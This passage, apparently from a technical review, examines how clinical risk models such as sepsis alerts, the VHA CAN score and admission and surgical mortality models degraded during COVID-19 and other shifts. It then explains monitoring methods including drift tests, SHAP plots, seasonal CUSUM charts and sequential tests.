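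Much of the disagreement may depend on what counts as sepsis. A patient whose organs are failing because of COVID-19 fits the general definition. An alert for that patient is correct under this definition but false if the hospital wants to find bacterial sepsis. Wong and colleagues note that many hospitals designed their response to sepsis alerts for bacterial infections, so even a correct alert could lead staff towards treatment that does not work against a virus. Settling the question would require the outcomes of the patients with alerts, separated by the cause of their illness, and neither paper includes them.

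### A lower outcome rate and a lower PPV

The best-measured drop in PPV comes from the US Veterans Health Administration (VHA). Its Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score estimates the chance that a veteran will be hospitalised or die within 90 days, and the VHA calculates it weekly for more than five million primary care patients. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examined version 2.5, a logistic regression trained on 2016 records and deployed in January 2019. The study applied the same coefficients to every year, took each veteran's last score in December and checked whether they had been hospitalised or had died by the following March.

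The CAN score is a percentile. A veteran with a score of 90 or more is in the riskiest tenth of all veterans that week, whatever the absolute risk. At this threshold, PPV fell from 18.3% for the scores of December 2016 to 14.3% for those of December 2020. The published counts of correct and false predictions show where the fall came from. (PPVs calculated from these counts differ from the headline figures by about 0.1 points, because the researchers estimated the latter by repeated sampling.)

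| Scores from December | Died or went into hospital within 90 days | Share flagged | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.76% | 9.99% | 48.4% | 18.2% |
| 2017 | 3.88% | 10.00% | 48.2% | 18.7% |
| 2018 | 3.89% | 9.99% | 47.3% | 18.4% |
| 2019 | 3.13% | 9.99% | 50.2% | 15.7% |
| 2020 | 2.97% | 9.99% | 47.8% | 14.2% |

PPV equals sensitivity times the outcome rate, divided by the share flagged. The share flagged is fixed at a tenth, and sensitivity was almost the same in 2020 as in 2016. With sensitivity held at exactly its 2016 value, the lower outcome rate gives

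0.484 × 0.0297 / 0.0999 = 14.4%

The lower outcome rate therefore explains 3.8 of the 4.0 points. In both years the model flagged nearly half of the veterans who later died or entered hospital. It flagged the same number of people each year, but fewer of them died or entered hospital in the second.

The pandemic may not have caused most of this drop. The largest single fall in the outcome rate, from 18.4% to 15.7%, was among patients scored in December 2019. Their 90-day follow-up ended in late March 2020, so the pandemic affected only about the last two weeks. Even if all admissions and deaths had stopped for those two weeks, the rate would have fallen by about 16%, but it fell by 20%. Kolla and colleagues compare 2016 with 2018 to measure gradual change, and 2019 with 2020 to measure the effect of the pandemic. They don't explain the largest fall, which happened between these two comparisons.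 Only the last 1.5 points, between the 2019 and 2020 scores, come from a comparison they designed to isolate the pandemic.

The outcome includes hospital admission, and many people avoided hospitals during the pandemic. A veteran who was ill enough to be admitted in January 2021 but stayed home and survived therefore counts as a false positive. Part of the lower PPV may reflect people going without care, as probably happened in western North Carolina after Hurricane Helene.

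Nineteen of the model's inputs also shifted noticeably between 2016 and 2020, mostly from 2019 to 2020. They included office and telephone visits, earlier hospital stays, blood pressure and several laboratory values. Kolla and colleagues list these inputs among the contributors to the model's decline, but when they retrained the model on 2016 data without them, performance fell just as much. This fits the arithmetic, which leaves very little of the decline for the inputs to explain.

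The decline also affected a measure of care that depends on the model. The Veterans Health Administration uses the flagged group to track whether high-risk veterans receive palliative care, which aims to relieve the symptoms of serious illness. The share who received it was nearly the same for 2018 (2.9%) and 2020 (2.8%), but the group receiving it had changed. The share of these patients who neither died nor went into hospital within 90 days rose from 61% to 69%.

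An emergency can lower the positive predictive value of both the CAN score and the Epic alert, but the two went wrong in opposite ways because their thresholds work differently. The CAN score always flags a tenth of patients, so an emergency can't increase the workload but can fill the list with people at lower risk. The Epic alert has a fixed cut-off on the score, so the number of alerts isn't capped.

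### When patients with minor complaints stay away

AUROC depends on how varied the patients are, though not on how common the outcome is. Patients with minor injuries are easy for a model that predicts hospital admission, because nearly all of them go home. If they stop coming, the remaining patients are harder to tell apart, and AUROC falls even if every predicted risk is still right.

A hypothetical department has three kinds of patient and a model that correctly predicts each kind's chance of admission. In an epidemic, three-quarters of the patients with minor complaints stay at home.

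| | Normal times | Epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Minor complaints, 5% admitted | 400 | 100 |
| Moderate complaints, 30% admitted | 400 | 400 |
| Serious complaints, 80% admitted | 200 | 200 |
| Overall admission rate | 30% | 41% |
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| PPV when the model flags serious complaints | 80% | 80% |
| Share of discharged patients whom it flags | 5.7% | 9.6% |

This is pure covariate shift. The model still makes the same correct prediction for each kind of patient, but AUROC drops by 0.06 and the share of discharged patients with a false alarm rises by two-thirds.

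The emergency department at Southampton General Hospital in England had a very similar pattern. In *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict admission from what staff know at triage, when patients are first sorted by urgency. They used about half of 82,402 adult visits from April 2019 to April 2020 for training. AUROC was 0.856 on later visits from before the pandemic and 0.826 on 4,726 visits during it. With the threshold set to catch 75% of admissions, the model gave false alarms for a larger share of the patients who went home during the pandemic. But average precision, which summarises PPV over all thresholds, went up. Duckworth and colleagues attribute the rise to the higher admission rate and warn that it could mislead anyone who tracked only that measure.

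Far fewer patients walked in, and fewer came with wounds, head injuries and limb problems. The hypothetical department shows that such a change could produce all three results by itself. It would even raise average precision, from 0.63 to 0.65. Something else may also have gone wrong in Southampton. Duckworth and colleagues say performance figures alone can't distinguish a change in patients from a change in how inputs relate to admission.

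The department's records also changed during the pandemic. At first, its system had no category for COVID-19, so staff entered vague complaints such as "unwell adult". The hospital later added one, but a model trained on earlier records treats the new category as a missing value. The more precise entry therefore gave the model less information than an old category would have. Staff also began to record vital signs for a much larger share of patients, partly because the hospital used them to assess the risk of COVID-19.

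Weekly AUROC stayed within its usual range in the first weeks of March 2020 and fell only later, although the patient population had already begun to change. The hospital never used the model in practice, so the study can't show whether the extra false alarms would have mattered to staff.

### Surgical deaths in Munich

Two studies from a university hospital in Munich tested models that predict death after surgery. About 1% of patients died both before the pandemic and during its first wave, so a change in the death rate can't explain any decline in the models' performance.

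In *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024) used software to build 269 models automatically from data on operations between June 2014 and December 2019. They then compared the models' performance in January to March 2020 with that in April and May. The average AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.87. The area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.22 to 0.07, on a measure where random guessing would score about 0.01.

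This comparison probably exaggerates the decline. Only 22 patients died in April and May, so the precision-recall area depends heavily on a handful of patients, and a single death at the top of the ranking could raise it by as much as 0.045. The models had also performed unusually well in the early months of 2020. On older operations that the researchers had held back from training, which included many more deaths, the average AUROC was 0.90 and the average precision-recall area was 0.12. Measured against those averages, AUROC fell by 0.03 in the first wave instead of 0.05, and precision-recall area fell by 0.05 instead of 0.15.

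Statistical tests comparing hundreds of models before and during the first wave gave very small p-values, but they don't remove this doubt, because every model was evaluated on the same 22 deaths. The tests show that the models collectively did worse on these patients, not that they would have done worse on another group of patients operated on in the same conditions.

Kagerbauer and colleagues also tried to protect the models in advance by giving older data less weight, training only on the last six months of 2019, or rescaling the numerical inputs. None of these methods prevented the decline. Favoring newer data could hardly have helped, since nothing in the 2019 records resembled April 2020.

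The other study, *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* (Andonov, Ulm and colleagues, 2023), followed the hospital for longer. It took a model trained on operations up to March 2020 and tested it in each later phase without retraining it.

| | Operations a day | Emergency admissions | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pandemic | 50 | 18.0% | 0.951 (0.941–0.962) |
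| First wave, April–May 2020 | 37 | 22.8% | 0.914 (0.871–0.957) |
| June–September 2020 | 53 | 18.3% | 0.931 (0.909–0.953) |
| Second wave, October 2020 – May 2021 | 50 | 19.1% | 0.944 (0.929–0.959) |
| June–October 2021 | 53 | 19.2% | 0.944 (0.927–0.961) |

The daily numbers are calculated from the published totals and count only each patient's first operation. In the first wave, the hospital operated on about a quarter fewer patients, and those patients were older and sicker. By the second wave, the number of operations and the AUROC were back to normal, although COVID-19 was still spreading. This suggests that the cancelled operations hurt the model's performance more than the virus itself did. The evidence is weak because the intervals overlap and the first wave includes the same 2,251 patients and 22 deaths as the other study. Andonov and colleagues also tested a neural network, whose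 performance didn't recover as steadily.

At a fixed threshold, the model's performance worsened moderately. It flagged 17 of the 22 patients who died in the first wave, a slightly higher share than before, but the share of survivors it flagged rose from 7.3% to 10.6%. These figures imply that positive predictive value fell from about 7.6% to 6.7%, a much smaller change than the drop in the area under the precision-recall curve suggests.

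### Two German hospitals with stable AUROC

Some models didn't get worse in 2020. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) built models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at a community hospital in Nürtingen and a heart and diabetes centre in Bad Oeynhausen. They trained the models on earlier years and tested them on later ones, up to 2021. AUROC didn't differ significantly between years for any of the six models. At the heart centre, the sepsis model's AUROC rose from 0.974 in 2019 to 0.984 in 2021, and the share of patients with alerts stayed at about 13%.

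At Nürtingen, alerts became more frequent for all three conditions. The sepsis figures show that a model's alerts can change substantially while its AUROC stays stable. The last row is the PPV the model would have if it caught every sepsis case, calculated as the sepsis rate divided by the alert rate.

| Sepsis model, Nürtingen | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 1.67% | 1.49% | 1.24% | 1.66% |
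| Patients with an alert | 11.9% | 13.1% | 14.7% | 17.2% |
| AUROC | 0.963 | 0.964 | 0.955 | 0.956 |
| Highest possible PPV | 14.1% | 11.4% | 8.5% | 9.7% |

Sepsis was equally common in 2018 and 2021, and the share of missed cases stayed about the same, so PPV must have fallen by roughly 30%. AUROC changed by less than 0.01. The rise in alerts began before the pandemic, and Cabanillas Silva and colleagues think it probably came from longer patient records. Patients stayed longer and staff recorded more about them, which gave each patient's score more chances to cross the model's threshold.

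The researchers conclude that the models remained equally useful, based on a measure called net benefit:

net benefit = correct alerts / patients − (false alerts / patients) × p / (1 − p)

Here p is the predicted risk at which the hospital raises an alert. For sepsis at Nürtingen it was 2.67%, so a false alert subtracts only 0.027 of what a correct alert adds. If 50 more patients in every 1,000 receive a false alert, net benefit falls by as much as if the model missed 1.4 more cases of sepsis. Net benefit can therefore stay almost constant through a large increase in false alerts. This is reasonable only if false alerts burden nurses that little, which is doubtful on a ward short of staff.

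Cabanillas Silva and colleagues also report no surge in alerts during the pandemic, but their figures cover whole years. Five weeks like those in the American hospitals, where the share of patients with alerts rose from 9% to 23%, would raise the yearly figure by no more than about a tenth. The sepsis alert rate at Nürtingen rose by 12% from 2019 to 2020. That increase could include a short surge or could be entirely a continuation of the earlier trend.

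### Admission predictions in Western Australia

Western Australia had its first large wave of COVID-19 only in early 2022, two years after the pandemic began elsewhere and after most residents had been vaccinated. Two studies from Perth follow admission models through the whole period. Both studies add up patients' predicted chances of admission to estimate how many beds the hospital will need that day.

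*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on visits to one general hospital in 2016 and 2017 and tested it on every quarter from 2018 to 2023. Its average AUROC was 0.875, slightly better than in the original data, but its bed estimates were off by an average of 7.4 a day, at a hospital with about 62 admissions a day. The model performed worst on every measure in the first quarter of 2022, during the COVID-19 wave.

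A model can rank patients well and still mispredict how many beds are needed, because errors in the same direction add up. With about 208 visits a day at the hospital, an error of 3.6 percentage points in the same direction for every patient would put the total off by 7.4 beds without changing the ranking. The result is harder to interpret because the model's training data were more than four years old by early 2022, so ordinary change over time had probably weakened the model before the wave arrived.

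The other study, *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), comes from the state's main children's hospital. It tested a model trained on visits from July 2018 to June 2019. Without retraining, the model's AUROC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024. Its average error rose from 2.7 to 10.6 beds a day, compared with about 38 daily admissions, because it predicted too few admissions. The inputs changed most from January 2022 onwards and had not returned to their earlier pattern two years later.

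By itself, a sudden fall in visits did little harm to this model's accuracy. Unstable patient numbers were a bigger problem. In the second quarter of 2020, children's visits dropped to 128 a day, from 169 in the quarter before. A version of the model that the researchers retrained every week was off by 2.0 beds a day in that quarter, or about 7% of admissions, which was its usual level. It did worst in the third quarter of 2021, when it was off by 5.0 beds, or 12%, and visits varied more from day to day than in any other quarter.

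### Models that use free text

The model at the children's hospital also used the triage nurses' written notes. A language model called BioClinicalBERT turned the notes into numbers, which the rest of the system combined with age, urgency and earlier visits. This is the closest thing to a test of language-model triage over several years, but BioClinicalBERT is far smaller than current chatbots and doesn't assign an urgency level itself. The study reports results for the system as a whole, so it's unclear whether the notes remained more or less useful over time than the other inputs.

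*From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025) tests general-purpose language models on shifts between datasets, from real hospital records to written case studies, and on missing data. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compares seven such models on 39,375 patients at a Greek university hospital between June 2024 and July 2025. Over the whole period, the two best models chose the same urgency level as the emergency doctors in 61.7% of cases. The main results don't compare seasons, although the records include a full winter and would make this possible. Neither study measures whether a language model becomes less accurate as patients change over time.

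Models that use written text can err in an emergency because people may describe the same illness differently once they have heard of a new disease. But text can also remain useful for prediction when the outcome rate changes. In *Predicting Critical Outcomes in Suspected Cardiopulmonary Emergencies Using Dispatch Narratives*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on notes from ambulance calls in Nanning, China, from 2021 to 2024 and tested it on calls from 2025. The model takes pairs of Chinese characters as inputs and does not use a language model. The patients' ages and main complaints were almost the same in both periods, but the share of patients with a critical outcome fell from 35.3% to 24.2%. Patients may have been less severely ill in 2025, or ambulance doctors may have recorded severity differently.

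The model still ranked the 2025 patients fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.81, and 78% of the tenth with the highest predicted risk had a critical outcome. But the predicted risks themselves were poor. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, was 0.188. Li and colleagues call this acceptable, but predicting the actual 2025 rate of 24.2% for every patient would have scored better, at 0.183. Nobody could have known that rate in advance, though, and predicting the earlier rate of 35.3% for everyone would have scored worse than the model, at 0.196.

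Part of the error came from training. To catch more critical cases, the researchers gave them extra weight in proportion to their rarity. Unless corrected afterwards, this weighting raises a typical patient's predicted risk from about 35% to about 50%. The lower outcome rate in 2025 then widened the gap between predicted and actual risk. Although there was no sudden emergency in this case, the outcome rate fell by more than it did in the veterans' data.

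### Storms, fires, heatwaves and cyberattacks

None of these studies follows a risk model through a hurricane, a wildfire, a heatwave or a cyberattack. The errors in such events can be estimated only roughly, from what is known about patients and records during them.

On the day Hurricane Isabel made landfall, for example, a model that used only the type of complaint would have predicted about 47 admissions at the six Virginia hospitals, based on the usual admission rate of 13%. There were about 68, so the prediction would have been nearly a third too low. The next day the model would have predicted about 118 admissions, slightly more than the actual total of about 109.

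A cyberattack could cause an error that nurses wouldn't notice from the alerts they receive. The hypothetical sepsis model described earlier catches 80% of cases and has a PPV of 47% when 10% of patients have sepsis. Suppose that an outage cuts off the measurements of half the patients, chosen at random, and that the software can't raise an alert without those measurements. Sensitivity falls to 40%, so the model misses 60% of the patients with sepsis instead of 20%. The share of patients with alerts falls from 17% to 8.5%, but PPV stays at 47% because correct and false alerts fall by the same proportion.

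## Detecting a harmful shift and telling it from the season

A count of missing measurements would reveal such an outage within hours. A hospital receives a model's inputs first and the predicted risks moments later, but it learns the true outcomes only after days or months. Monitoring the inputs and predictions leaves time to act but doesn't show whether the predictions have become less accurate. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

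### Inputs and missing values

A hospital can check daily whether each input has its usual average, spread and share of missing values. This check matters most for laboratory results, because a new batch of reagent or a new analyser can shift them even when the patients have not changed, as *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* points out.

*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift of this kind at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli healthcare provider. Clalit's model estimates chronic patients' risk of hospital admission within a year and helps nurses decide whom to contact first. One of its 48 inputs is the patient's latest result for lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme that damaged tissue releases into the blood. Clalit switched to a new test kit for the enzyme in March 2023, and its monitoring software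 detected a shift in the values in mid-2023. The values kept diverging for 18 months, presumably because patients had their next blood tests at different times.

Because the outcome takes a year to observe, Clalit could not have measured the model's accuracy on patients scored after the switch until spring 2024. Monitoring the inputs gave a warning about nine months earlier. When Clalit reran the model with and without a correction for the new kit, the effect on predictions was small. After 18 months, the kit would have changed the predicted risk by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than one point for about 1%. Noori and colleagues call such errors clinically meaningful, but they don't report whether nurses would have contacted different patients.

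If the software keeps using an old result until a new one arrives, counting missing values isn't enough. At the University Hospital of Bern, Noori and colleagues logged the predictions of an intensive care model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate result was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The model had partly learned that doctors test the patients who worry them, so it predicted lower risk when the result was old. In an outage or a shortage of tests, its predicted risk could therefore fall for patients who were getting worse. An earlier study of the model on old records had found only a minor effect because it left out the times when measurements were missing. A hospital can catch this problem by tracking the age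 of each value.

### Predicted risks and the alert rate

Monitoring each input of a model with 60 inputs takes 60 charts, and most of the inputs may hardly affect the predictions when they change. A hospital can instead monitor the predicted risk, a single number per patient that combines the inputs in the way the model uses them. The alert rate is the simplest summary of these risks, but it misses any change that doesn't move patients across the alert threshold. A two-sample test, like the one Subasri and colleagues used in Toronto, compares the whole distribution of current predicted risks with the distribution in a past reference period.

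One such test uses the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It starts with a measure of how similar two predicted risks a and b are:

k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)² / 2σ²)

The result is 1 for identical risks and close to 0 for very different ones, and σ sets how quickly it falls. If r and r′ are the predicted risks of two random patients from the reference period, and c and c′ those of two current patients, then

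MMD² = average k(r, r′) + average k(c, c′) − 2 × average k(r, c)

If nothing has changed, patients from different periods are as similar as patients from the same period, and the result is 0. Any difference between the distributions makes the result positive.

Suppose a model gives only two scores, 5% and 45%, and σ is 0.2. The share of patients with the higher score rises from 9% to 21%, as the share with a sepsis alert did in the spring of 2020. The average similarity is 0.858 within the reference period, 0.713 within the current period and 0.773 between the two periods, so MMD² = 0.858 + 0.713 − 2 × 0.773 ≈ 0.025.

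To interpret that number, the hospital has to find out how often chance would produce one as large. It pools the patients from both periods, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and calculates MMD² again. It does this 999 times. To get the p-value, it counts the shuffled results at least as large as the real one, adds one and divides by 1,000. The test assumes that the scores are independent, but hourly scores from the same patient are not, so including them all would make the p-value far too small. MMD also ignores direction, so a fall from 21% to 9% would give the same 0.025.

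Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, tested a version of maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) on simulated shifts in 130,486 images of the retina. They compared it with a second model trained to tell old images from new ones, which it can do only if the two sets differ. With 1,000 training images and 500 test images, the second model detected a shift in image quality every time, while MMD detected it 42% of the time. A shift in the mix of male and female patients was much harder to detect. The second model needed 30,000 training images to detect it 79% of the time, and the other methods failed. A single predicted risk is far simpler than an image, so these sample sizes don't apply directly to hospital risk scores.

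### The contribution of each input

A test on predicted risks can show that they have changed but not which inputs are responsible. Duckworth and colleagues addressed this in Southampton with SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the inputs. An input's SHAP value is the average change in the prediction when the model learns that input's value, taken over all the orders in which it could learn the inputs. Their method has five steps:

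1. Train the admission model on visits from before the pandemic and leave it unchanged.
2. Calculate the SHAP value of every input for each later visit.
3. Remove the plus and minus signs and divide by the total, so that the contributions for each visit add up to 1.
4. Average each input's share over all visits in a week.
5. Plot the weekly shares and look for inputs whose share has moved.

Suppose arrival by ambulance adds 0.20 to a patient's score, a fast breathing rate adds 0.15 and a young age subtracts 0.05. The shares are then 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%. Without the division in the third step, a rise in the admission rate would increase the average contribution, even if the model relied on each input as much as before.

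Duckworth and colleagues' SHAP plots show that breathing rate, manner of arrival and the triage nurse's more detailed description of the complaint gained importance before and during the first lockdown, which began on 23 March 2020. AUROC fell only later, so the plots could have given an earlier warning. But simply tracking the share of patients with recorded vital signs, which also rose, might have worked just as well. The researchers set no alarm threshold and report no false-alarm rate.

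The season also affects these plots. The contribution of breathing rate had already peaked from December 2019, probably because of flu. Duckworth and colleagues suggest using such peaks as an early sign of viral illness in the community. However, the data include only one December, which is not enough to tell how large a normal winter peak is.

SHAP values depend only on the model and its inputs, so they stay the same if outcomes change for patients with the same inputs. Duckworth and colleagues argue that falling accuracy with stable SHAP values would point to concept shift, though they acknowledge their method can't formally detect it. The comparison also requires patients' outcomes to measure accuracy.

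### Accuracy after the outcomes arrive

Once outcomes are known, the hospital can check accuracy directly. Guan and colleagues give the basic rule, which is to raise an alarm when a measure such as AUROC falls more than a set margin below its value in the original validation. Label delay, the time between a prediction and the recording of the true outcome, limits how soon the hospital can do this. The delay is a few hours for a model that predicts admission from the emergency department, 90 days for the veterans' CAN score and a year for Clalit's model.

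Early outcomes can be misleading. Suppose 20 of 100 flagged patients will return to hospital within 30 days, ten of them in the first week. After that week, the hospital knows of ten returns and doesn't yet know the outcome for the other 90 patients. PPV looks like 10% if it counts those 90 as false alerts and 100% if it leaves them out, but the true figure is 20%. A fair early check compares the seven-day return rate with the same rate in an earlier period.

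*Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools* describes a model that predicts emergency visits by cancer patients within 30 days. Its developers use "leading" indicators to check the model before the 30 days are over and "lagging" indicators once the outcomes are known. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020) describes a system that compares predicted risks with outcomes as they arrive, warns staff when calibration worsens, and selects data they can use to update the model.

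Some outcomes are known soon enough to measure a model's accuracy during a storm. Noori and colleagues studied an Epic model that predicts whether patients at Mount Sinai in New York will miss an appointment, an outcome the clinic knows the same day. They matched 2.9 million predictions from May to December 2025 with official records of heatwaves, thunderstorms, flash floods and winter storms. During these events, the share of missed appointments rose by an average of 5.5 percentage points from its usual 18.8%, and AUROC fell by up to 0.084 from 0.646. AUROC probably fell because events such as floods keep reliable patients away as well as unreliable ones. The model predicts attendance rather than illness, but this is one of the few measurements of how any hospital model performs in bad weather.

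*Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* (Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in Amsterdam of a model that predicts whether a blood culture will be positive, so that doctors can avoid needless tests. The model ran in the background for 3,035 emergency visits from October 2021 to September 2022, and doctors never saw its predictions. The researchers plotted its monthly AUROC and two other measures of accuracy on control charts, which show whether a value lies outside its normal range of variation. All three measures stayed within their limits, although about 11% of the patients had COVID-19, which was absent from the training data. The researchers also charted the share of patients admitted to hospital, which did go outside its limits, probably because COVID-19 rules and treatment were changing.

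Schinkel and colleagues conclude that the model is robust, but their charts could have missed a serious decline. An average month had about 253 visits and 34 positive cultures. At an AUROC of 0.78, that gives a standard error of about 0.05, so limits three standard errors from the mean would be about 0.63 and 0.93. A drop to 0.65 in one month would not have set off an alarm. The monthly values ranged from 0.68 to 0.86, about what chance alone would produce. The study also covered each month of the year only once, so it can't separate a seasonal change from a trend.

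### A control chart that expects the season

Several slightly bad months in a row can be informative even if none of them is outside the limits. A CUSUM chart, short for cumulative sum, adds up such small deviations. To allow for the season, the hospital first estimates the expected value μₜ for each week t, either from earlier years or from a sine and cosine of the date. It then expresses the actual value yₜ as a number of standard deviations σₜ above or below that expectation:

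zₜ = (yₜ − μₜ) / σₜ

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + zₜ − 0.5)

C starts at 0, and the chart raises an alarm when C passes a limit, here 4. Subtracting 0.5 each week keeps ordinary variation from building up. This chart detects increases, and a second chart with the sign of z reversed detects decreases.

Suppose a hospital expects 120 alerts in the first week of autumn and five more each week after that, with a standard deviation of 10. This year's counts are somewhat higher than expected. The last column shows what would happen in a normal autumn if the chart's expected count were fixed at 120 every week.

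| Week | Expected alerts | Actual alerts | z | CUSUM | CUSUM in a normal autumn, always expecting 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 132 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 125 | 138 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 130 | 141 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 135 | 150 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 140 | 151 | 1.1 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 145 | 160 | 1.5 | 4.7 | 5.0 |

The chart with a seasonal baseline raises an alarm in week 6, although every week was less than two standard deviations above the expected value. The chart without a seasonal baseline raises an alarm in week 6 of a normal year.

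If weekly values are independent and normally distributed, this chart gives a false alarm about once every six and a half years and detects a lasting rise of one standard deviation after about eight weeks. A chart that signals only when a single week is three standard deviations above the expected value would take about 44 weeks to detect the same rise.

A CUSUM chart also adds up errors in the expected value. If the season in this example started three weeks early, every week would have 15 more alerts than expected. The chart would raise an alarm in week 5, even though the season was otherwise normal.

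### The choice of reference period

The expected value depends on whether the hospital uses data from one fixed past period, the weeks just before the current one, or the same weeks of earlier years. Suppose a hospital has 2,000 patients a week, and the share with an alert rises and falls smoothly over the year between 10% in mid-July and 16% in mid-January. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, that a monitor would find with each reference period. Chance alone typically moves these figures by about 0.8 points.

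| What is happening | Fixed full year, three years ago | Previous four weeks | Same week, average of three earlier years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal January peak | +3.0 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Normal October, when the share rises fastest | 0 | +0.9 | 0 |
| Slow rise of 1 point a year, season aside | +3.0 | +0.05 | +2.0 |
| Sudden, lasting rise of 3 points, first week | +3.0 | +3.0 | +3.0 |
| The same rise, fifth week | +3.0 | 0 | +3.0 |

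Comparing the current alert rate with a fixed reference period sets off an alarm every winter. Comparing it with the previous four weeks avoids this but misses slow change, so the alert rate could double over a decade without an alarm. After a sudden shift, the four-week comparison also stops giving an alarm in the fifth week, because all four reference weeks are then abnormal too, and staff might conclude that the problem is over.

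The same weeks of earlier years work best in this table, but only if those years were normal. In 2026, a monitor that used the previous five Januaries would include the pandemic Januaries of 2021 and 2022. Suppose the alert share was 16% in the three normal Januaries and 23% in the two pandemic ones. The average is 18.8%, so a rise to 19% this year would look like almost no change. The median is still 16%, so comparing with it would show the full three-point rise. Leaving out the pandemic years also works, but three winters give only a rough idea of how much winters normally differ.

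A hospital could compare current data with the previous weeks to catch sudden changes, and with the same weeks of earlier years to catch slow ones. Real winters vary more from year to year than this smooth wave does, so the hospital should first run any combination of the two comparisons on its own past records and count the alarms.

### False alarms and repeated tests

A well-calibrated test gives a p-value below 0.01 on 1% of days when nothing has changed. A hospital that runs it every day can expect 365 × 0.01 = 3.65 false alarms a year. If the daily results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 97%. Testing 20 inputs separately would produce about 73 false alarms a year. Consecutive tests often share most of their data, as when each covers the past 30 days, so false alarms tend to cluster and can look like a lasting shift.

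Noori and colleagues report an alarm in Bern that was probably false. They used a CUSUM chart to track the difference in AUROC between men and women over 18-day periods. In early February 2026 it reached 0.231, just above the warning limit of 0.225, and then fell again. They think the small number of patients in each period caused the spike.

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to use a stricter threshold. To keep the yearly risk of a false alarm at about 10%, a daily test needs a p-value threshold of roughly 0.0003. But the smallest shift it catches half the time is then about 40% larger than with a threshold of 0.01.

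Sequential tests limit the total risk of a false alarm no matter how often the hospital checks the results. One kind keeps a running score of the evidence. Suppose a model's PPV should be 20% and the hospital wants to know if it has dropped to 10%. The score starts at 1. Each new outcome multiplies it by the probability of that outcome at a PPV of 10%, divided by its probability at 20%. A correct alert multiplies the score by 0.10/0.20 = 0.5, and a false alert multiplies it by 0.90/0.80 = 1.125.

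If PPV is still 20%, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1.125 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the score ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%, even if the hospital checks after every alert for years. If PPV has dropped to 10%, the score reaches 100 after about 125 alerts. The 20% baseline should vary with the season, as PPV does.

This test is slow to detect a late shift. After 500 normal alerts, the score is typically so low that it would need about 730 alerts at the lower PPV to reach 100. A CUSUM chart avoids this delay because its score never goes below 0, but it will eventually give a false alarm if it runs long enough. As a compromise, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, set the limits of their CUSUM charts so that the chance of any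 false alarm over 4,000 patients is 10%.

### Harmless shifts and hidden failures

Even a correct alarm shows only that the data have changed. With enough patients, almost any difference is statistically significant. If a million patients in each period have a score, a rise in the share with high scores from 10.0% to 10.2% is nearly five standard errors, though it would hardly matter to a ward. Dolin and colleagues therefore recommend two separate tests. The first asks whether the data have shifted, and the second asks whether performance has dropped by more than a margin τ that clinicians consider important:

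no alarm: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ  alarm: M₀ − M₁ > τ

Here M₀ is the model's performance before deployment and M₁ is its current performance. The second test needs outcomes, which often arrive late or are expensive to collect.

A harmful shift can also go undetected. In the earlier example of winter and summer patients who look the same but have risks of 6% and 2%, no test on inputs, predicted risks or SHAP values would detect the difference. A failure in a small group is hard to detect even with outcomes. If sensitivity falls from 80% to 40% for a group that includes 5% of sepsis cases, overall sensitivity falls only to 78%. At a hospital with 100 cases a month, the monthly figure varies by about four points by chance, so it would take about three years to clearly distinguish the drop from chance. Monitoring each group separately detects such failures sooner, but requires more tests and produces more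 false alarms. Sensitivity can differ widely between groups. The retinal model that Koch and colleagues tested detected between 50% and 79% of cases needing referral, depending on the patients' ethnicity.

Information from outside the model can help staff interpret an alarm. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) reviews 94 studies of monitoring in many industries and notes that engineers often keep what they know about seasonal patterns and data systems in chat threads and private notes, so whoever investigates the next alarm may not find it. A hospital could keep a dated list of new test kits, software updates, protocol changes and nearby closures, together with local virus counts. If alerts and positive flu tests both rise three weeks earlier than usual, an early season is the likely cause. If alerts rise the day after a software update, staff should check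 the update first.

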